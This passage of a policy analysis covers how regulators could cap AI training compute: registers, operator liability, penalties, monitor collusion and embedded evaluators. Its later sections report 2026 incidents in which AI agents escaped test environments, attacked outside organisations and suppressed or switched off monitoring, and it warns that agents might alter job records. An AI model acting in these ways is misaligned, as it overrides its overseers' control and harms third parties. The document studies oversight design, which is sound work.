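A total above the cap doesn't prove that the customer broke it, because the jobs may have trained different models. To find out, the operators could compare the traffic that left their sites during training, and the regulator could look at which earlier runs each application named. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 argument by Seferis and Fist that operators can detect divided runs, provided that each can reliably tell what kind of work its own chips are doing. The register therefore depends on the classification programs, and their errors carry over into it.

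### Trade secrets and privacy

Each entry in the register would show how much computation a company is putting into its next model and roughly when it will finish, which developers guard closely. It would be better for a regulator to keep the register than a group of operators, who compete with one another and could use the entries to approach each other's customers.

To protect customers, Heim and colleagues suggest that operators might report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That works for a single operator's checks but not for a register, which must include lawful jobs to add them up. One compromise would be to enter each customer under a code and let officials see the name only when the customer's total passes the threshold. The register would also need a date for deleting old entries, set after the model is no longer used as a starting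 point for new models.

A sensor installed to detect training could also help someone steal the model. Gargiulo and Kulp point to earlier studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters, and even to reconstruct users' text. Less frequent readings should reveal less and may still be enough to detect training. Accuracy barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the number of readings 256-fold, and the simulated site meter needed only two a second. Software on the site could also analyse the readings and send the regulator only its conclusion.

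*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes limiting checks to large-scale computing, to protect small users' privacy, and having all parties examine the sensors before they are installed. It also recommends that several parties approve any enforcement action, because a tool for stopping dangerous runs could also be used to stop a political opponent's. Waiting for several approvals could delay an urgent stop, so a law could let operators pause a job on their own authority for a day or two and require the regulator's agreement to keep it stopped for longer.

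## Operator liability and penalties

A customer who lies convincingly can pass every check at a licensed facility. Lawmakers then have to decide whether the operator is liable for the training run, and how large a penalty would make other operators check more carefully. Most of the evidence on such penalties comes from banks, which have similar duties under money-laundering rules.

### When a customer deceives the operator

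In the earlier example, a customer books 10,000 H100s for 60 days under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and declares five separate models. Suppose its company papers are real but it has forged its training logs. The five groups of chips actually train copies of one model and merge them every 20 minutes, so the finished model takes 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator compares the logs with its traffic records, sees only short bursts of data between the groups, and accepts the declaration. Inspectors uncover the run three months later.

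Under strict liability, an operator pays the penalty for an illegal training run even if it was careful. The regulator only has to prove that the run took place on the operator's chips, which helps because the operator holds most of the evidence. Strict liability also gives operators a reason to devise checks that the rules don't require. But an operator that discovers a violation exposes itself to the penalty by reporting it. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen argued in 1994 that strict liability can lead companies to monitor their employees less, because monitoring makes the state more likely to learn of an offence. A large reduction in penalties for self-reporting would fix much of this problem.

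Under a negligence standard, the operator pays only if a reasonable operator would have done more. American judges often apply a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, in which a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Here the precaution might be re-running a random 2.9% of the training, which would have exposed the lie because parameters merged with other groups' copies would not match the logs. The booking comes to 14.4 million chip-hours, or about $29 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, so the check would cost about $840,000.

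If one large job in 2,000 breaks the cap, that check is worth its cost only when an illegal run does more than $1.7 billion of harm. If the bursts of traffic raised the chance to one in 20, the threshold would fall to $17 million. A court would have to put a dollar value on the harm from a run that may have done no visible damage, so the outcome would be hard to predict.

If liability requires knowledge, an operator that believed a customer's false statements is not liable. An operator that never checked its traffic records would be even less likely to be held liable, unless the law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

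A safe harbour protects an operator that carried out prescribed checks, such as verifying the customer, comparing the logs with the traffic and entering the job in a shared register. The operator in the example did all this and pays nothing. Its costs are predictable, but it has no reason to do more than the prescribed checks, which can become outdated. This run would have met a checklist written when training needed constant traffic between chips.

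| Standard | Does the deceived operator pay? | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | New and better checks | Operators may hide what they find |
| Negligence | Depends on what a court calls reasonable | Checks worth their cost | Nobody can price the harm reliably |
| Knowledge | No | Acting on known violations | Rewards not looking |
| Safe harbour | No, if it did every listed check | Doing the listed checks | The list goes out of date |

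A licensing law could apply different liability standards depending on who controls the facts. A customer cannot deceive an operator about how many chips it released, whether the job had approval, or when the approved budget ran out, so strict liability suits those failures. A safe harbour suits cases where the customer lied, provided that an operator loses it by ignoring a warning sign. The operator's liability in the example would then depend on whether regular bursts of traffic between supposedly separate models counted as a warning sign, and after the Covenant-72B run they probably should. Even an innocent operator should have to stop the job, preserve the records and, if the weights are still on site, keep them there.

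### How large a penalty has to be

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. A firm that weighs only money will obey the law if:

**chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation**

If a firm would gain $1 billion from an unapproved training run and has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $5 billion to deter it. A $3 billion fine would be too small, because the firm would expect to lose only $600 million. If the state also confiscates the gain, the fine only has to exceed $4 billion, since the firm's total loss on being caught is the same.

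The operator in the example gains much less than its customer, at most the $29 million in rent.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for a $29 million gain | Penalty needed for a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $580 million | $20 billion |
| 20% | $145 million | $5 billion |
| 50% | $58 million | $2 billion |
| 90% | $32 million | $1.1 billion |

Placing duties on operators makes economic sense because a penalty too small to deter a developer can be enough to deter the operator it depends on. This advantage shrinks if the developer shares its gain with the operator. If the developer paid an extra $100 million for the operator's silence, the penalty needed at a 20% chance of detection would rise from $145 million to $645 million. The advantage disappears when the operator and the developer are the same company.

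The condition also assumes that the firm can pay the penalty. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full. An operator with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, whatever the statute allows. With a 20% chance of detection, its expected penalty is at most $10 million, so the threat deters only violations worth less than that to the firm, about a third of the rent in the example.

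The state may hesitate to penalise a very large firm, even one that can pay. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted serious failures in its anti-money-laundering controls and paid $1.9 billion under an agreement that deferred prosecution. Staff of a congressional committee later reported that Justice Department leaders had turned down a recommendation to prosecute, partly out of concern for the financial system. They feared a collapse like that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after its conviction in 2002. The Supreme Court reversed that conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

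A cloud company whose machines run hospitals and banks could reasonably expect leniency. A firm that expects leniency multiplies the penalty by the chance that the state will impose it. If that chance is one in four, the penalty has to be $20 billion to deter the firm as much as a guaranteed $5 billion would, and a government would be even less willing to impose the larger penalty.

### What can replace fines

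Losing a licence hurts even a firm that can't pay a fine, because it loses future income as well as present assets. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that had broken an earlier settlement over exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The ban ended in July, after President Trump intervened and ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. The ban was a stronger threat than a fine, but so strong that the government withdrew it. The episode supports withdrawing a facility licence in stages.

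The officer named in a facility's licence could be personally liable for starting an unapproved job or overriding an alarm. An employer can reimburse the officer's fine but can't protect the officer from a prison sentence. If the officer were also liable for honest mistakes, good candidates might refuse the post, and those who accepted it would have a strong reason to turn away any unusual customer.

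Insurance gives a company a financial stake in how carefully an operator behaves. US law requires the owner of each large nuclear reactor to buy $500 million of private cover, and all owners contribute after a larger accident, up to about $16 billion in total. An insurer of data centres could likewise inspect sites and charge careless operators more. But an illegal training run may cause no damage that anyone could claim for, insurers seldom cover fines for deliberate violations, and they have no record of past losses from which to set premiums.

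A bond ensures that money is available for a penalty, because the operator deposits it before receiving a licence. If the regulator has a 20% chance of detecting a violation that gains the operator $29 million, the bond would have to be $145 million to deter it. At a capital cost of 8% a year, this would cost a site with 10,000 H100s about $11.6 million annually, nearly a fifth of the yearly cost of its chips. With an 80% chance of detection, the bond falls to $36 million and the annual cost to $2.9 million. Spending on metering and inspections may therefore deter violations more effectively than a larger deposit. The chips, worth about $310 million at this site, could also serve as a bond, but only if the regulator's claim to them comes ahead of the lenders'.

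### When third parties make good enforcers

The usual account of this kind of liability comes from *Gatekeepers* (1986), by the corporate law scholar Reinier Kraakman. A gatekeeper can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor does by declining to sign a company's accounts. Kraakman sets four conditions for penalising gatekeepers who fail to refuse. First, the misconduct must be serious and hard to deter by punishing the wrongdoer directly. Second, the gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to stop it. Third, they must be able to stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has in the market. Fourth, the law must be able to induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

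Operators meet the first two conditions fairly easily, because a developer that expects an enormous gain may accept almost any fine, and an operator earns money from every run it accepts. If a customer can go to a foreign operator or a warehouse of unlicensed chips, a refusal only moves the run. Reliable prevention therefore depends as much on the limit on unlicensed chips as on the operator's honesty. Operators can count computation with little effort, but proving that two jobs belong to the same run takes much more.

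Banks meet the conditions less well. A launderer can choose among thousands of them, and each sees only part of a chain of payments. Banks are also partly informants rather than gatekeepers, because much of their duty is to report suspicions, often after the money has moved.

### How high fines can ruin the reports

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explains how penalties for missed reports can make reporting less useful. The government can see whether a bank filed a report, but not how suspicious the bank was. If the fine for a missed report is very high, the bank protects itself by reporting almost everything, and investigators can't tell which reports matter.

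In a simplified model, an operator reports a job if the chance that it is illegal, multiplied by the expected penalty for not reporting it, exceeds the cost of a report. If a report costs $10,000 and the expected penalty is $1 million, the operator reports any job with more than a 1% chance of being illegal. If the expected penalty is $100 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%. If five large jobs in 10,000 are illegal, the average job has a 0.05% chance of being illegal, which is above that threshold, so the operator reports every job. Investigators who had time for 105 inquiries and picked jobs at random would have only about a 5% chance of examining at least one of the five.

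Takáts recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would make them hold back the weakest ones. A computing regulator has an easier remedy, because it could automatically receive basic figures on every large computing job. Operators would add a report only when they had a specific suspicion, and the regulator could test their judgement with planted cases.

Banking figures are broadly consistent with the model. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them about their activity in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, the median heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that about 10%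 of reports in the EU led to further investigation.

These percentages understate the reports' value, since investigators also search the database without telling the bank. The volume has causes besides fear of fines, including the growth of electronic payments and online fraud.

TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion to US authorities. According to the Justice Department, it had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, while three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One launderer gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Regulators also capped the assets of its US retail banks, which limits growth in a way that a one-off fine does not.

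TD monitored too little, and Takáts's remedies would not have helped with that. If the bank had expected a 20% chance of being caught, a $3 billion penalty would have outweighed any gain below about $600 million, which should have been enough to make monitoring worthwhile. Its managers either thought detection was much less likely or did not expect so large a penalty. Operators should therefore face separate penalties for failing to monitor and failing to report. An inspector can establish a failure to monitor by checking whether the meters and logs are running, without judging how suspicious any customer was, so a heavy penalty for that failure carries little risk of prompting useless reports.

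### Liability under the November 2026 US rule

The US rule on renting chips to companies tied to China and other arms-embargoed countries uses two standards of liability. Its data-centre control, which has a threshold of about 760 H100s, applies only if the supplier or operator has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which includes awareness of a high probability. Officials may infer that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. This makes it harder for operators to avoid liability by choosing not to look than under a pure knowledge standard, but an operator deceived by a convincing lie would probably still not be liable.

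According to WilmerHale, the rule's separate licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, depends on where the chips are going, regardless of their use. US law generally allows civil penalties for export violations without proof of fault, so a supplier that mistakenly ships chips to Malaysia without a licence could still be penalised.

Under a new provision, BIS may also notify a company by letter that particular shipments need a licence, after which the company can't claim ignorance. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS may do the same for a whole class of transactions by amending the regulations. Suppliers may also have duties after a sale. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a party that later learns of a restricted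 use may have to notify BIS and seek authorisation.

#### Penalties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the main penalties. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil maximum is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also bar a company from receiving American goods. It threatens to put foreign persons involved in evasion on the Entity List or under a temporary export ban, and it plans consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

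The maximum civil penalty could deter an operator but probably not a developer. Because the rule treats a change of use as a transfer of the hardware, BIS would presumably base the penalty on the value of the chips, not the rent. An unlicensed rental of 1,000 H100s would involve about $31 million of hardware and a maximum penalty of $62 million. A year's rent at $2 an hour per chip is $17.5 million, so that penalty would outweigh the rent if the chance of detection were above 28%.

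Actual penalties can be lower than this. As of 2023, BIS's largest stand-alone civil penalty was $300 million, imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate for sales to the Chinese company Huawei. BIS described it as more than twice the estimated profit. A penalty of exactly twice the profit deters a violation only if the chance of detection is above 50%.

#### Were the earlier services already illegal?

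BIS bases its claim that its October 2023 rule always covered some rentals on the phrase "for an entity". According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble to the new rule that this control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips.

BIS has a reasonable textual argument, because "for" can naturally include a customer who never handles the goods, and shipping chips abroad is clearly an export. The 2009 opinion that computing services fall outside the rules need not contradict this, since the 2023 rule concerned the shipment of chips.

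The case against BIS's reading is stronger on fairness. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote computing, as National Law Review (2026) points out, and its wording would not have led a company to BIS's test of whether a Chinese customer uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Wiley concludes that export controls did not bar remote access before November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) is more cautious and calls that position arguable. American courts can set aside a penalty if an agency gave no fair notice of its interpretation, so they might uphold BIS's reading for future shipments and still refuse to punish past ones.

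Companies that rented out chips have to decide whether to report themselves before any court rules on whether those rentals were lawful. BIS's penalty guidelines roughly halve the starting point for the fine for companies that report themselves. Considering only the fine, a company is better off disclosing if it thinks BIS is more likely than not to discover and prove the violation. But disclosure makes it harder to argue later that the service was lawful. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, so rentals from late 2023 remain open to penalties until late 2028.

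#### May Commerce license a computing service?

BIS's earlier advice left computing services outside export rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Its later support for the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed, raises doubt about whether it already has authority over these services. WilmerHale reports that Congress described the bill as an expansion of authority, which suggests that existing law does not cover them.

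The rule partly avoids the problem by regulating hardware. Commerce has clear power over exported chips and what their recipients do with them, so a licence requirement for a change of use has a fairly secure legal basis. But Jones Day describe the result as a licence requirement based on services provided through the use of goods. The weakest provision is the 90-day deadline for operators already serving restricted customers. These operators have their chips and are not changing how they use them, and WilmerHale find that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

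The rule's origins may also matter in a dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS has to enforce it. A quick ruling is unlikely because the 2018 Act exempts export rules from the usual judicial review. A company could raise constitutional objections or argue that BIS exceeded its powers, perhaps as a defence if BIS charged it. It can also comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

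### Prison terms in the superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set the same maximum prison sentence for individuals as export law, 20 years, but with a lower standard of fault. Export crimes must be wilful, whereas Tom's Guide reports that the bill would cover certain company decision-makers, and people outside the company, who violate it recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The operator in the example would probably not be reckless if it had found the customer's explanation convincing, but it might be if an engineer had warned that the five models were exchanging updates and a manager had let the job continue.

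The 20-year maximum sentence would apply only in some cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders and Casar compare it to the sentences for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Twenty years is also the maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme, but making a nuclear weapon without authority has carried at least 25 years since 2004.

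Under the bill, companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. The threat of dissolution is credible against a small laboratory, but much less so against Google or Microsoft, whose customers would lose their email and cloud services. For companies of that size, the prison terms and the seizure of particular models or chips are probably more serious threats.

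## Operators that train their own models

A fairly modest penalty can deter an operator that earns only rent from an illegal training run, but not one that also profits from the model. Several of the largest AI developers own the data centres where they train, and others rent from their own investors.

### Who owns the chips and who owns the developer

Google trains its Gemini models mainly in its own data centres, on chips it designs. Meta trains on its own clusters, and xAI built a site in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. In each case the operator and the customer are parts of the same company.

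OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, but several of their suppliers are also major shareholders. The table lists the main ties and when the companies announced them or the press reported them. The ownership percentages change with each funding round.

| Supplier | Tie to OpenAI | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Stake of about 27% (October 2025); OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services | Agreed to invest up to $5 billion (November 2025); Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of cloud services |
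| Amazon | $38 billion cloud contract (November 2025); agreed to invest up to $50 billion (February 2026) | Had invested $8 billion by the end of 2024; supplies much of its computing power |
| Google | Rents it some computing power (June 2025) | Stake of about 14% (March 2025); deal for up to a million Google chips (October 2025) |
| Oracle | Contract worth about $300 billion over five years (September 2025) | – |
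| Nvidia | Agreed to invest $30 billion (February 2026) | Agreed to invest up to $10 billion (November 2025) |

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that cloud firms' investments in OpenAI and Anthropic required the developers to spend a large part of the money on the investor's own services. The November 2026 export rule requires chip suppliers to ask about a foreign data centre's customer checks, and Nvidia, one of those suppliers, now owns part of the developers that use many of these data centres.

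Treating the training department as a customer stops a developer from avoiding the checks by classing its computing as internal, a loophole that Heim and colleagues wanted closed. But it doesn't give anyone in the company a reason to refuse a training run.

### How a shared profit weakens the checks

When an operator rents out chips, the invoice is fairly good evidence of how much computation the customer used. The customer would object to paying for chip-hours it didn't use, and the operator would lose money by leaving any out. A developer that trains on its own chips may never issue a bill, so the only record of the computation could be the company's own log.

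Owning shares in the developer has a similar but weaker effect. The deceived operator in the earlier example earned $29 million in rent. If the developer gained $1 billion from the run and the operator owned 27% of the developer, the operator's share of that gain would be $270 million, more than nine times the rent.

| Operator's position | Operator's gain | Loss needed to deter it, 20% chance of detection | Loss needed, 80% chance of detection |
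|---|---|---|---|
| Independent landlord | $29 million | $145 million | $36 million |
| Landlord with a 27% stake | $299 million | $1.5 billion | $374 million |
| Same company as the developer | $1 billion | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |

A stake can also make an operator more careful, because a shareholder loses money when the regulator fines the developer or confiscates the model. The figures in the table assume that the developer keeps its gain. If the regulator could always take that gain away, a stake would matter much less.

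Rival companies might also tolerate each other's breaches. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all build AI models and rent chips to competitors, so each can see something of its rivals' training. Suppose an operator could gain $200 million by reporting a competitor's illegal run, because the competitor would lose months of work. The competitor would then have reason to report the operator's own breaches, which are worth $50 million a year to the operator. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, those future breaches are worth $450 million (50 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1), more than the gain from reporting, so the operator stays silent. This requires no agreement between the two companies, so investigators would find no messages proving one.

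This kind of silence is fragile. If there were a 30% chance each year that somebody else would expose the breaches, their value would fall to about $85 million, and reporting the competitor would become profitable. AI companies also criticise one another fairly freely in public, and Musk has sued OpenAI. Tacit tolerance is therefore a less pressing danger than self-checking, but it would become more likely if there were fewer large operators.

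### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers check parts of their own designs. At Boeing, employees paid by the company do this work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part itself, and the accident rate fell for decades while it delegated checks this way.

It failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when one sensor indicated it was too high, and during development the company gave the software more power to do so. Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and Boeing agreed to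 pay $2.5 billion to settle the criminal case.

Investigators for a US House committee found a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Staff who metered training runs at a developer's own site would be in much the same position.

Congress kept delegation in 2020 but changed its terms. The FAA now approves the individual employees who do the checks, and can penalise a company that interferes with them. Since September 2025 the FAA and Boeing have also alternated weeks in issuing the final certificates for some new aircraft. A computing regulator could similarly do its own count of the computation in randomly chosen weeks and compare the result with the company's figures for the other weeks.

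### When paying off a monitor is worthwhile

Giving the job to an outsider removes the employer's pressure, but the developer may still be able to buy the outsider's silence. Economists have modelled this since Jean Tirole's work on collusion in the 1980s. In its simplest form, a side payment is possible when:

**developer's gain > chance of exposure × monitor's loss if exposed**

The right-hand side is the smallest payment the monitor would accept. If a monitoring firm would lose $10 million in future fees and faced a 20% chance of exposure, it would want at least $2 million, which a developer expecting to gain $1 billion could easily pay. The developer's own risk of a penalty lowers what it will offer, but probably not to $2 million. The monitor's potential loss would rule out the deal on its own only if it reached $5 billion, and no AI evaluator is anywhere near that size. The payment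 could also be a contract for other work, or a well-paid job for the person who signed the report.

| Remedy | How it makes a deal harder | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ownership | The operator no longer shares the developer's gain | Expensive where one company designs the chips, the site and the model together |
| Common fund and random assignment | The monitor's income doesn't depend on pleasing the developer | Needs enough qualified monitors |
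| Repeat checks | The chance of exposure rises | The second checker needs the same access as the first |
| Whistleblower rewards | The developer has to buy the silence of more people | Staff may fear dismissal |
| Leniency for the first to confess | Each party to the deal has to fear the other | Needs at least two separate parties |

Separation is possible without selling the data centres. The European Union's 2009 energy laws required companies that both generated electricity and owned the high-voltage grid to sell the grid, hand its operation to an independent body, or keep it in a subsidiary under strict rules. The second option would suit computing fairly well, since Google could keep its buildings and chips while an independent body controlled the release of chips for large runs. The body's staff would have to understand Google's systems well enough to know what they were releasing,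 so some would probably come from Google.

Rewards for reporting can work even if each employee is unlikely to report, because many people may know about an illegal run. If 30 employees know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). If a reward and protection from dismissal raise each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 79%. Employees influence one another, so these figures are probably too high, especially for a small and loyal team.

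Leniency has a good record against price-fixing cartels. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity from prosecution to the first member that confessed before an investigation had started, and applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. An operator that faced a $500 million penalty and saw a 30% chance of the developer confessing first would expect silence to cost it $150 million, even without counting the risk of being caught by inspectors. But when a company trains on its own site, the operator and the developer are the same company, so they can't compete to confess first. The regulator would have to offer immunity to individual managers and engineers.

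### The pollution audits in Gujarat

A field experiment tested several of these remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit to the state pollution board. Until the experiment, every factory chose and paid its own auditor. The board already recertified auditors every two years, could strike off those who filed false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

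*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with the board that changed the audit system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

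Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard, and many of the false figures lay just below the limit. In the reformed group this share was 23 percentage points lower. Factories in that group then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the board reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

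Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more honestly about the factories in the reformed group. This makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors, and suggests a regulator can get better reports from the monitors it already has.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But they explain why each part probably needs the others. Without repeat checks, an auditor who is paid a higher fee can still take a side payment as well. With only repeat checks, an auditor who hopes to be hired again still benefits from a reputation for leniency. With only random assignment, an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements will skip them.

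Small textile factories differ greatly from AI developers. Each factory had invested less than about $2 million, which limited what it could offer an auditor, and 42 audit firms worked for the factories in the first year. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, so there are few to choose from at random.

With so few AI companies, a dishonest monitor would also be less likely to face a repeat check. At a 20% rate, an auditor who falsified reports for five factories had a 67% chance that at least one would be checked again (1 − 0.8⁵). A monitor with one large client and one false report would face only a 20% chance. A computing regulator could repeat every check on the largest runs, since Belfield expects at most 20 of them a year.

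### What companies reported about themselves in 2026

The test incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly AI companies find and disclose their own failures. From 11 to 13 July, experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts from August, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It announced the incident on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

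The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's own account that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. California, which sued OpenAI in November, also alleges that the company missed or ignored warning signs for weeks beforehand. No court has tested these allegations.

Anthropic took longer to disclose its breaches. On 30 July it said that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The earliest breach had gone undisclosed for at least three months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to an ITPro report that misconfigurations at one outside testing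 company, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared contractor can spread one mistake to several companies, which is a risk with any small pool of monitors.

Late disclosure seems to be common among AI companies. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, they often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The disclosed cases probably make self-reporting look better than it is, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found or reported. California's attorney general says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

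OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has met the same problem. It told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. On 16 September it adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain. In early October it voluntarily reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Licensed sites could face a similar risk, because a developer's own AI agents might alter the job records even if its staff were honest.

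Delays of this length would matter under a cap on training runs. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in eight days, about a third of a 10²⁵ cap. In three months they perform 3.9 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the cap. An oversized run would probably stay hidden for longer than a cyberattack. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken into its servers, but when a company trains too large a model on its own chips, there is no outside victim to report it. The regulator would need its own meters on the site, or an insider, to detect the run.

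### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this. Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, which testing the model can't reveal.

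Anthropic has largely kept its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise the redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

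These terms could be useful for a cap on training runs. Anthropic says it can't publish information about compute and training, and offers evaluators deep access instead. An embedded team with that access could compare a run's size with the size approved, although METR's published task is to assess risks, incidents and practices.

Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. It has said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. But it pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which is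 reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI is running embedded assessments as a set of limited pilots. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are examining whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. The non-profit Transluce was due to start a six-week review in early December, so its findings can't appear before mid-January 2027.

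Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the terms of the pilot. Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on each request for more access, and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the full version. Transluce describes the access as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

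In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the four organisations good choices but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge. That seems right on the published terms. He also thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Rules on fees would not cover such an offer, though OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

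| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the monitor | Factory | Random draw | Anthropic | OpenAI, including individual staff |
| Who pays | Factory | Central pool | Anthropic | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who receives the findings | Factory and regulator | Factory and regulator | Anthropic; limited publication | OpenAI's board committee; public version with redactions |

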